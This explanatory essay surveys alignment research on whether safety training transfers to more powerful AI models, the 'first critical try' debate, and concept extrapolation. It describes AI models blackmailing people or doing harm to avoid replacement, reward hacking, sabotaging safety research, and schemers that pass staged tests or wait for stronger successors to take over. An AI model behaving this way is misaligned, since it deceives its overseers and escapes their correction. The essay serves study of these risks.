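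The researchers hypothesized that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning instead of just correct choices, so they expected that teaching the content of the constitution more directly would also help. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, few of which resembled the test, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment on a smaller type of model, the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning, which matters because developers rarely stop training a model after one safety technique.

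Even so, Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to know how far the approach will extend. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and they have no systematic evidence of how the effects change with model size. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

### Two lessons from the same cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the role of reasons in a more controlled way. They hypothesised that examples of good behaviour often fail to show which general principle the model should learn. Similarly, a program trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin is always at the far right may learn to go right instead of seeking the coin.

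Li and colleagues used preferences about cheese as a toy model of the problem. A set of conversations in which an AI prefers cream cheese to Brie could teach a model to like affordable things, to like American things, or just to like cream cheese. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents that gave a different reason for the preferences, and then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the documents about affordability then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

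Li and colleagues call the added stage, which comes between pre-training and fine-tuning, model spec midtraining. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. The researchers next tested the method in scenarios where an AI agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations without tools.

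| Model | Before | Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | Midtraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The percentages are average rates of harmful behaviour, and they show a large improvement on a task whose format was new to the model. The subject was less new, because Li and colleagues had written a spec focused on self-preservation and the temptation to protect one's goals. Midtraining's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also shrank with more data. At the largest scale they tried, Qwen3-32B did about equally well without midtraining if the conversations included written reasoning.

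They also compared ways of writing the spec. Explaining the values behind five rules made the model behave better in new situations, and so did breaking the rules into many detailed sub-rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing one fault, in which a model distorts its own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations and to 12 per cent with sub-rules.

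### Fixes that worked on larger models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported the most extensive success in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They studied ten failures, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, they chose a model of roughly 2 to 7 billion weights with plenty of room for improvement. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed and tested training methods, each limited to about half an hour on one processor.

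Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. They used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent. This discouraged the agents from fixing the behaviour in only one kind of test.

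The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent, for giving in to users' beliefs, to 96 per cent, for "reward hacking", which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For every failure, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the improvements on the unseen benchmarks persisted in all ten cases.

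Most of these transfers were between models of different sizes, and four of the ten also changed the model family. The largest increase in size, for power-seeking behaviour, was from a Llama model with 3 billion weights to a Phi model with 14 billion. Success after both changes is stronger evidence that a technique transfers than success after one. Still, this 4.7-fold increase is small compared with the range of sizes over which developers would eventually want a technique to work.

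The result is weaker because Chen and colleagues had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to try on larger models, so it was not a fully independent test of those methods. They therefore also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation and another judges the replies. They had not used Petri scores to choose the methods, and the methods still improved behaviour for almost every failure, on both the small and the larger models.

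The fixes may also have weakened other abilities. The small models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the study's check for lost abilities because its samples were too small to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

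Another experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

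Anthropic presented this as a step towards having Claude align its own stronger successors. The agent began a new search on Opus 4.8 instead of carrying over the fixes found on small models, so this is not an example of direct transfer. It used Petri both to guide the search and to measure the final result. The experiment shows that the search procedure can work on a commercial model when developers can safely train and test that model itself.

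### Narrow training with broad effects

In other experiments, training a model on one narrow task changed its behaviour on many unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Anthropic researchers found a related effect in November 2025. They trained a model on factual material about reward hacking, then rewarded it on tasks whose scoring it could cheat. The model learnt to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. The researchers reduced this wider misbehaviour with a form of "inoculation", in which training instructions ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it unasked.

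Given these results, testing a model only on the original task looks less adequate. A developer who checked only the security of the model's code would miss most of what the training had done. The results also show that surface resemblance can be a poor guide to what training will change, since insecure code and harmful advice look very different.

One explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and later training makes some of them more prominent. A careless or malicious programmer would write insecure code, so training on it may strengthen that kind of character in every conversation. Some evidence for this comes from Wang and colleagues, who in 2025 identified patterns of activity inside the networks associated with toxic characters and found that strengthening them increased bad behaviour across many tasks.

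If the explanation is right, good behaviour trained in one area should spread to others too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They wrote realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction, and rewarded a model for showing those traits. These conversations made up 5 per cent of the model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model received the same amount of training without them.

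The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 alignment and health evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained the model only on conversations about health and measured it on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. On programming tasks that could not be completed honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6 to 40 per cent.

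They also tested whether the conversations alone caused the improvement. When they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations. This suggests that the reward for good conduct was the cause.

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. The trained model refused in 23.9 per cent of cases on the alignment evaluations and 2.7 per cent of everyday chats, compared with 13.2 and 1.5 per cent for the comparison model. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

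The gains were smaller on evaluations drawn from real use. The trained model did better on 14 of the 16, by an average of 3.6 points. It may therefore behave somewhat better in artificial tests than with ordinary users, although the real-use evaluations may also just have differed in content.

The model may also have had to generalise less than it seems. Evaluations of honesty in medicine and of cheating in code look different, but a single tendency towards honesty could improve both. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and regard it as part of their hypothesis, but their evidence for a common tendency is modest. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between scores on different alignment evaluations was only about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. The strongest common factor accounted for 28 per cent of the variation, more than the 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance.

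### Explanations before and after the result

These experiments do not isolate what makes a technique transfer. The trial on Sonnet 4 tested one method and changed several things at once. The tests on larger models kept the same benchmarks and counted any improvement over a model without the fix as a success. A harder test of the successful methods, or an easier test of EM posterior, might have given the opposite impression. Most of the evidence also comes from companies that work on their own models and decide which results to publish.

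Varied training and testing seems to help. Chen and colleagues found that methods did not generalise when the agents optimised them on a single benchmark. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to some of the training conversations and made the standing instructions in them more varied and complex. The model never needed the tools, but it improved somewhat faster in agent tests. Neither finding shows how much variety is enough for a system with abilities that today's models lack.

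In some cases researchers had no theory that predicted the outcome. Wen and colleagues explained the failure on Sonnet 4 after it happened. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study mostly adapted published methods and kept whatever scored well. When the failure to be fixed was giving in to users' beliefs, 98 per cent of the agents' proposals used variations on one published technique. Kutasov and colleagues were surprised by how little the first 10,000 transcripts helped, and only later came to think that reasons matter more than correct choices.

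In other cases, researchers started with an explanation, and an experiment then supported it. Li and colleagues expected documents about reasons to determine what a model would learn from ambiguous examples. Kutasov and colleagues expected documents about the constitution to reduce blackmail. Jagadeesh and colleagues expected good behaviour to spread as bad behaviour had. Each group formed a general idea from earlier results and tested it in a new setting, which is practical theory building on a small scale.

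But they predicted only that a technique would help, not by how much or at what point it would stop helping. By contrast, researchers who copy settings such as the learning rate from small networks to large ones have a mathematical theory of when this should work. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict what their methods will do in new settings.

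A theory that could justify deployment would also need to predict failures. The condition from the weak-to-strong study is a modest candidate, because it implies that methods like EM posterior will fail wherever the strong model's own preferences are weak. Researchers could test this by measuring those preferences on a dozen new datasets and recording where they expect the method to fail before training the students.

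## The argument that tests on weaker systems cannot cover powerful ones

In the experiments so far, researchers could try a technique in a new setting, watch it fail and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody will be able to do this with an AI powerful enough to defeat the people overseeing it. Yudkowsky set out most of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone. Soares added, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), that developers will have to rely on a theory of cognition, meaning a scientific account of how the AI's mind works. Written as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

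1. Sooner or later, people will depend on an alignment technique to control a system that could defeat its overseers.
2. Nobody can safely test what such a system does when it really has the chance to defeat them.
3. The increase in capability changes properties on which the technique depends.
4. If the technique fails at that point, nobody will be able to correct the failure.
5. So success on weaker systems is not enough evidence, and people will need a theory that is right on the first attempt.

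Yudkowsky calls this attempt the "first critical try". He would accept a useful AGI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and does not ask for a proof of safety. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle. He writes that researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but they lack the century of failed attempts that such a textbook would draw on.

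In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the two periods Before and After. Before is the period when AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. In the After period, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Researchers need a technique that works After, but they can collect evidence only Before.

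Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, accused Yudkowsky of often confusing this argument with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. A commenter quotes him in a discussion of *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a later defence of the argument. Yudkowsky himself says that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. The five steps above rely only on the weaker claim that this information will leave out something essential.

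### Whether anyone has to align a dangerous system

Weak AIs are safe because they can't do much, but Yudkowsky argues that if one developer built only those, someone else would build a stronger one. In 2022, he estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do so too. He concluded that the leader would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example, which he does not recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs (the processors developers use to train AI), but a system able to do that would itself be dangerous.

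People could also agree not to build such systems. Yudkowsky thought in 2022 that an agreement among the big developers would only delay them, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. He and Soares now call for a halt, and Soares has recommended other routes to a better future, such as uploading human minds to computers. Their argument is about what happens if development continues, so an effective halt would make its first premise false.

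In a 2025 discussion of the book, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, objected to treating takeover as a single event. He expects skills such as hacking and making biological weapons to develop at different stages, while companies steadily give AIs more autonomy. Another participant compared the problem to a football team that has trained but never played a match. Barak replied that there is no single "Game Day", because people already use these models in the real world. But he accepted that if AIs became deeply embedded in infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, they could do any amount of damage, quite possibly including human extinction. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how the world would reach that point.

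In an essay on controlling the motives of advanced AI, Carlsmith argues for a weaker requirement. He calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI in it could successfully go rogue, and he argues that an alignment technique has to work only on the dangerous inputs that the AI will actually meet. He also rejects the idea that a modestly capable AI's motives must survive its transformation into a vastly superhuman one. If the AI would have to escape from its developers to transform itself, then an AI that chooses not to escape never transforms itself. The developers need to align only this AI, which can then help them align a somewhat stronger successor.

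This replaces one large leap with several smaller ones, but Carlsmith points out that each new leap to dangerous inputs can also be tried only once. Ten independent leaps would each need about a 99 per cent chance of success to give a 90 per cent chance that all of them succeed. The leaps would not be independent, because a well-aligned AI could improve the odds for its successor and an AI with a hidden flaw could worsen them.

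### Testing what an AI does with a real opportunity

Soares compares the testing problem to choosing a dictator. Before giving Bob control of a country, people might make him the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job. If he behaves well there, they learn little about what he would do once he commanded the army.

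Carlsmith calls the same difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test an AI on safe inputs, then rely on it to behave well on dangerous ones. As the AI becomes more capable, it can do serious harm in more situations, so fewer inputs are safe to test. Even talking to a superintelligence might be dangerous if it were good enough at manipulation.

Testers could stage a fake opportunity, but how much they learn depends on whether the AI believes it is real. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI is a "schemer", which behaves well only so that people will trust it with real power. The AI then passes 1,000 staged tests. If a schemer can always recognise a staged test, it would have passed them all too, so the chance that this AI is a schemer is still 10 per cent. If each test had an independent 1 per cent chance of tricking a schemer into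 revealing itself, a schemer would pass all 1,000 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. The chance that this AI is a schemer would then fall to about one in 200,000. The test results are the same in both cases, so the testers need some other way to find out which case they are in.

Carlsmith hopes that researchers might eventually use tools for reading and altering a network's internals to change what the AI believes about its situation, somewhat like inducing a hallucination, instead of building an elaborate fake world. He doesn't think developers can count on this. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, add that researchers would need a theory of cognition to predict what state the AI's mind would enter if the opportunity were real, and to judge whether their simulation produces that state. If the theory is wrong, the test may be worthless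 even if the AI passes it.

The lack of a direct test is not always a serious problem. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. People can trust each other this way partly because they know a lot about how humans think, and they know much less about AIs. But researchers can quickly and cheaply put an AI through far more situations than any human, and see how its behaviour changes when they alter its training. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to reach the point where people have better reason to trust a roughly human-level AI with an option to take over the world than to trust a human with it.

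### What changes as AIs become more capable

Engineers sometimes get complex things right the first time, as in the moon landing, an example from Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). They usually do this by first working in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. Carlsmith thinks a core part of the worry about first critical tries is that AI developers will have no sufficiently similar settings, but he does not assume that they will lack them.

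Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect large differences between weaker and more powerful AIs. A more intelligent AI has new options and new ways of thinking, so it may have problems that weaker AIs never showed, or that developers thought they had already fixed. For example, it may behave well in order to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky guesses, for want of better information, that about half the problems of superintelligence appear only after AIs begin to deceive people in this way. An AI may not seriously consider overthrowing its developers until even later, when it expects to succeed.

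Researchers can try to produce such problems early by creating model organisms. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps if they foresee all the dangerous problems, manage to produce them in weak systems, and find solutions that still work when the problems arise in powerful ones. He doubts that they will do all of this.

Yudkowsky also expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it does not correct a wrong goal that leads to good behaviour in every training situation. His precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but once people had developed advanced technology, they invented contraception. He stresses that human desires had led people to reproduce for tens of thousands of years before many of the conditions for this disappeared at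 about the same time.

Christiano considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy, because developers can deliberately shape an AI's training. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the range of behaviour that humans show today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

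A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, argued in a personal reply that selection affects only the features that make a difference while it is going on. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can hardly tell orange from green, although humans can easily tell them apart. An AI could similarly have a feature that makes no difference in training but becomes important later. Even dog breeders, who started with an animal they understood well, could not produce pugs without also giving them breathing problems.

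A critic answered that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions that fit their training data. The critic said the argument therefore had to show that the simple solution training is likely to find is a bad one, not just that many different AIs, most of them bad, would pass the same tests. The staff member agreed that networks have this tendency but doubted that it was strong enough to solve the problem.

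Christiano's comparison with breeding makes it more plausible that alignment techniques will keep working long enough for well-behaved AIs to help with the next stage. The gap between weak and powerful systems remains, since he expects breeding to fail eventually too. In 2022, he put the risk of humanity losing control in this way at around 20 per cent.

Carlsmith suggests that developers should increase an AI's capabilities and expose it to dangerous inputs in separate steps. They should make it more capable while it has access only to safe inputs, test it thoroughly, and only then expose it to dangerous ones, so that the AI that gets the dangerous opportunity is the one they tested. He compares this to predicting whether a very nice person would kill you for your money, which is easier than predicting what the same person would do after taking a new drug that increases intelligence.

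His plan has four steps. Developers get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, make sure it is not faking, learn how its behaviour carries over to new kinds of input, and give it instructions that rule out going rogue. He expects faking to be the hardest problem. Once developers have excluded it, they can learn much more from ordinary experiments on distribution shift.

Suppose an AI has learnt not to press a button that would give it more computing power, but has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Its developers can also leave fans of three other teams out of its training, then check that it doesn't press the button when it first meets them. If it doesn't, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans. This is direct transfer, and it works because the developers have evidence that the new setting resembles the old ones in the relevant way.

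Carlsmith admits that an AI's first real chance to seize power may be unlike any shift that developers can study safely. He suspects that they can't entirely avoid "stepping into the unknown", especially if the AI has also become more capable. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he discusses the concern in Yudkowsky and Soares's book about AIs with alien motives. He is more optimistic than they are that the attempt might work, but shares their alarm at having to make it.

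### Learning from smaller failures

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having no second chance. If each design has a 30 per cent chance of working, a developer who can make ten independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that works.

His critics reply that AI will fail many times before a failure is fatal. Christiano expects trial and error to provide a lot of feedback, as it does in ordinary research and development. Carlsmith adds that people might catch AIs trying to take over and could learn from those attempts.

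Barak pictures a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. The consequences of failure range from an AI leaking private data, because someone tricked it with instructions hidden in a document, to human extinction. Researchers can study which alignment methods keep working at the many stages in between. Like Shah and colleagues, he assumes that progress will be fairly continuous. The book's story includes a 16-hour run on 200,000 GPUs, and Barak finds it implausible that a technique would work before such a run and completely fail after it. He does not think developers will succeed by default. But if their methods are inadequate, he expects the harm to grow roughly exponentially, so people would see many bad outcomes well before extinction.

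Warnings of this kind are less likely if AIs deliberately avoid giving them. Another participant in the discussion described a case in which schemers can reliably hide their intentions above capability level X and can take over above a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study schemers only below X, but their methods would have to work up to Y. The schemers they caught might also be unrepresentative, because they would be the ones that hid badly. If schemers had compatible goals, a weaker one might even wait and let a stronger successor act.

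Barak thinks it unlikely that a model would care only about taking over the world, identify with future models and wait for them to act. He agrees that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but thinks researchers could learn useful things about them from current and upcoming models. They might learn, for example, that the problem is getting worse and that they have no good solution.

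His case is strongest for failures that AIs do not try to hide, such as mistakes and crude cheating. For hidden failures, it depends largely on how soon AIs become able to take over after they learn to hide their intentions. If this happens quickly, researchers will have studied systems close to the dangerous ones. If it takes a long time, all the visible failures may come from much weaker systems.

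A third participant pointed out that developers could make serious failures rarer without limiting how bad they can be. For instance, a technique that cut the rate of disasters from one in a thousand tasks to one in a million would produce a reassuring record, but the next disaster could still be too large to learn from.

### A steam engine without brakes

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with building the steam engine, the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, in between. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that if developers only have to train away faults that are easy to detect, alignment is at the trivial or steam-engine end, and he expects them to succeed in that case.

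Michael Dickens disagreed in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay from around the turn of 2026. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and later inventors made the design practical. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly crashed it into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine designing the vehicle in 1765, knowing only about pumps and similar devices, and dying if they get it wrong.

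In Dickens's main scenario, a developer finds and fixes the misalignment in an AI that is almost powerful enough to kill everyone. When the developer moves on to superintelligence, the old techniques fail in ways that small adjustments would fix, but the new AI passes the tests and escapes before anyone can make them. In another scenario, the developer knows how to align the AI but skips the work to stay ahead of a competitor. Dickens guesses that even if alignment is easy and the techniques carry over, misalignment has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction.

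Several commenters read the scale differently. One took it to measure total effort, perhaps in person-hours, regardless of how people spend it. Another thought that the scale, read charitably, already includes the difficulty of succeeding the first time, which would place Dickens's scenario further towards the hard end. Others took the steam-engine case to mean that current methods keep working up to superintelligence, or that nobody has to be right the first time. One of them also asked how Dickens got from saying that a new, catastrophic problem could appear at some step to saying that one is likely to.

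If the scale already accounts for first tries, Dickens's title is misleading, because the world he describes is harder than the steam engine. He has a better case if the scale measures only effort, because the same hours of work might not have been enough for inventors who could not scrap a bad engine and try again. The commenter's question about likelihood is harder for him to answer. His main reason to expect failure is that people can't predict the properties of an AI that can out-think them, which would make a surprise possible but does not show how probable it is.

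Cugnot's missing brakes also illustrate how designers can prepare for a new setting by reasoning about it. Testing pumps could not have revealed the need for brakes, but people had been stopping carts for thousands of years, so a designer who thought about what vehicles do could have foreseen it.

### Whether theories face the same gap

Even if the argument succeeds against direct transfer, it does not automatically favour practical theory building, because theorists also have to extrapolate from weak systems. Soares accepts this, listing as one of his three obstacles that most theories don't work on the first real try. He warns that scientists' theories of complicated systems often fail in a fundamentally new environment. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* concludes that researchers must find a way to iterate on the full problem.

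Soares's example is Newtonian mechanics, which made remarkably accurate predictions in a great many domains. It is good enough for putting a satellite into orbit but not for sending a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. According to Newton, an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. Relativity multiplies this by

1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At 7.8 kilometres a second, about the speed of a satellite in low orbit, the correction is roughly three parts in ten billion. At half the speed of light it is 15 per cent, and at 99 per cent of the speed of light the true momentum is about seven times what Newton's formula gives. Physicists who tested the formula on everything they could throw or fire in 1850 would have found no error. As Soares notes, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as the one in Mercury's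 orbit.

The example weakens the defence that people can check a theory's stated assumptions. Newton stated that time passes at the same rate everywhere, and for two centuries most physicists saw no reason to doubt it. Physicists can now calculate where his theory is accurate enough to use, but only because they have the theory that replaced it.

To avoid this problem, a theory of alignment would have to explain why the difference between weak and powerful systems does not matter. Cryptographers have such an explanation for the one-time pad, a code in which the sender combines a message with a random key of the same length. For any given coded text, every possible message of that length corresponds to exactly one key, so an eavesdropper who sees only the coded text learns nothing about the message except its length. The proof holds however much intelligence or computing power the eavesdropper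 has, so cryptographers do not need to test the code on ever better codebreakers.

The proof assumes that the key is random, stays secret and is never reused. In the 1940s, American codebreakers read some Soviet messages because the Soviets had reused parts of their keys. A more capable opponent could also steal a key or trick someone into revealing it. A theory of alignment could have the same weakness if a powerful AI could undermine the theory's assumptions in ways that a weak one could not.

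No comparable proof covers an AI's motives. Soares wrote in 2023 that researchers were nowhere close to a theory of cognition that accurately predicted even their laboratory data. If people have to use a new theory, he recommends that they rely on it as little as possible and use the AI only for the least demanding task that is enough to end the danger. A satellite launch similarly stays within the range where Newton's theory works.

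## Concept extrapolation: building a theory on image classifiers

Research by Armstrong's own group is a natural case of practical theory building to examine. It concerns what happens to an AI's goal when the AI comes to understand the world in new terms, which is one part of the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares raise.

### Goals and the terms they use

A system can pursue a goal such as "make people happy" only if it can identify people and happiness. Armstrong calls such categories and quantities features, and a system's overall description of the world its world model. Model splintering occurs when the world model changes and the features a goal relies on no longer occur together or stop making sense. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to carry the goal over to the new model.

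On AXRP, Armstrong took his first examples from physics. The concept of energy changed slightly with relativity, but the new concept clearly descends from the old one. The concept of temperature split into two. One is a precise quantity that physicists define through energy and entropy, and the other is the sensation of heat, which neuroscientists study. An instruction to keep someone warm could refer to either, and the two differ when the person has a fever.

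Some extrapolations are trivial, such as recognising that a car in a new colour is still a car, while others take generations. One of Armstrong's favourite examples is the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote the phrase did not intend this, but he considers it a successful extension of a moral value to a new setting.

An AI usually becomes more capable partly by acquiring a better world model. If its goal is still defined in terms of the old model, it may pursue something its developers never wanted. Armstrong wants the AI to be able to develop its goal together with its model. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, argues that AI alignment requires this ability.

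### Translating between two models of a gas

Armstrong's mathematical version consists of a set of features, a probability distribution over their values, and a translation from one set of features to another. He used a gas as an example.

In the older model, the features are pressure (P), volume (V) and temperature (T). The ideal gas law relates them by PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. Expressed as a probability distribution, the law gives all the probability to combinations that satisfy the equation. In the newer model, the features are the positions and velocities of the gas's particles. The translation turns any arrangement of particles into a pressure, a volume and a temperature. Pressure, for example, becomes the average force the particles exert per unit area of wall. A physicist can then translate the newer model's probabilities into the older model's terms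 and compare the two models.

If they match exactly, the newer model is a pure refinement, which explains the old law without correcting it. This would happen if the particles took up no room and did not attract one another. Real particles do both, so the result is closer to the van der Waals equation:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here *a* reflects the attraction between particles and *b* reflects the room they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres, while the van der Waals equation predicts about 22.1. In a 25-litre container, the two predictions differ by less than half a per cent. Armstrong's formalism allows for a measure of distance between models, so it can represent an old model that is nearly right in typical situations.

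Suppose a controller has to keep the pressure in the small container below 23 atmospheres. It would cool the gas if it used the older model, but not if it used the newer one. The goal still makes sense under the newer model because pressure has a clear meaning in terms of particles. "Happiness" has no agreed definition in terms of neuroscience, let alone particle physics.

Armstrong expressed the formalism in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures map onto one another. He was pleased that it could represent any change of world model, including very strange ones. But this generality is also a limitation, because he could easily construct toy examples where concept extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. In the failures, there are usually too many possible extrapolations and the consequences of choosing badly are too severe. He was not sure the formalism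 would be useful except as a tool for thinking.

### Faces with words on them

The experiments began with a case in which two features agree throughout the training data. Aligned AI, Armstrong's company, released a set of photographs called HappyFaces in 2022 and explained it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" printed across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". A classifier can therefore get every label right by reading the word or judging the expression.

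Armstrong thinks of this as a small model of wireheading, in which an AI takes control of the signal that measures its success instead of doing what the signal is meant to measure. An AI rewarded for producing "happy" pictures might learn to print "HAPPY" on frowning faces.

The algorithm also receives unlabelled photographs, some of which show a smile with "SAD" or a frown with "HAPPY". It has to use these and the labelled set to produce two classifiers, one for text and one for expression. A person can then settle which one the developers wanted by labelling a single conflicting photograph. This label is more informative than an ordinary one, which applies to one picture, because it shows which feature the algorithm should classify in every picture.

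The difficulty depends on the "mix rate", the share of unlabelled photographs in which word and face conflict. Aligned AI tested the classifiers on a separate set with equal numbers of all four combinations of word and expression. Scores below about 75 per cent mean little, because even two copies of a text reader would average 75 per cent. The copy meant to judge expressions would be right on half the photographs. At a mix rate of 10 per cent, Aligned AI's best method scored 92.5 per cent.

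One commenter suggested that this was a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled photographs into four groups by appearance, use the labelled set to recognise two of them, and work out both classifiers from the result. The commenter did not expect this simple approach to win the benchmark, but the suggestion shows that the task's designers had decided in advance that there were two features to find, whereas an AI in a new environment would not know how many ways its goal could split.

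### What unlabelled data contribute

Armstrong's main theoretical lesson came from an even simpler task. Each image contains two handwritten digits, one above the other. In the labelled images, either both digits are 0 and the label is "zero", or both are 1 and the label is "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A network could also use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments, because they all fit the labels equally well.

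Now add unlabelled images with a 0 above a 1, or a 1 above a 0. Among rules that treat all images of the same kind alike, only four fit the labels:

| Rule | 0 above 1 | 1 above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top digit | zero | one |
| Read the bottom digit | one | zero |
| "Zero" if either digit is 0 | zero | zero |
| "Zero" only if both digits are 0 | one | one |

The new images never separate the left and right halves of a digit, so there is no need to decide which half the label refers to. If they did, the network would need different candidates. Armstrong concluded that unlabelled data, or more generally the AI's world model, determines which features are worth separating. He said this insight came from the practical work on images.

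Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), at Stanford, had already formalised much the same idea in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They start with all the classifiers whose error on the labelled data is below a small threshold, and treat two of them as equivalent if they give the same answers on every unlabelled example. This reduces an unmanageable collection to a finite number of groups. Armstrong acknowledged that one could connect his insight to existing work in philosophy and computer science, and described it as something obvious that he had never thought of in that way. The experiments therefore improved his group's understanding more than the field's.

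Lee and colleagues also published a method, DivDis, that produces the candidates. They illustrate it with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which a classifier can sort by animal or by background. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. Training penalises every head for mistakes on labelled photographs, and penalises each pair of heads for giving statistically related answers on unlabelled ones. The second penalty is their mutual information:

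I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over every pair of answers a and b, and p(a, b) is how often the first head gives a while the second gives b. The sum is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because both heads could use the background and give opposite answers on every unlabelled photograph.

A person then labels the photographs on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in the desert, and DivDis keeps the head that gets most of them right. In tests where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly, DivDis did better with four such labels than two conventional methods of further training did with 128.

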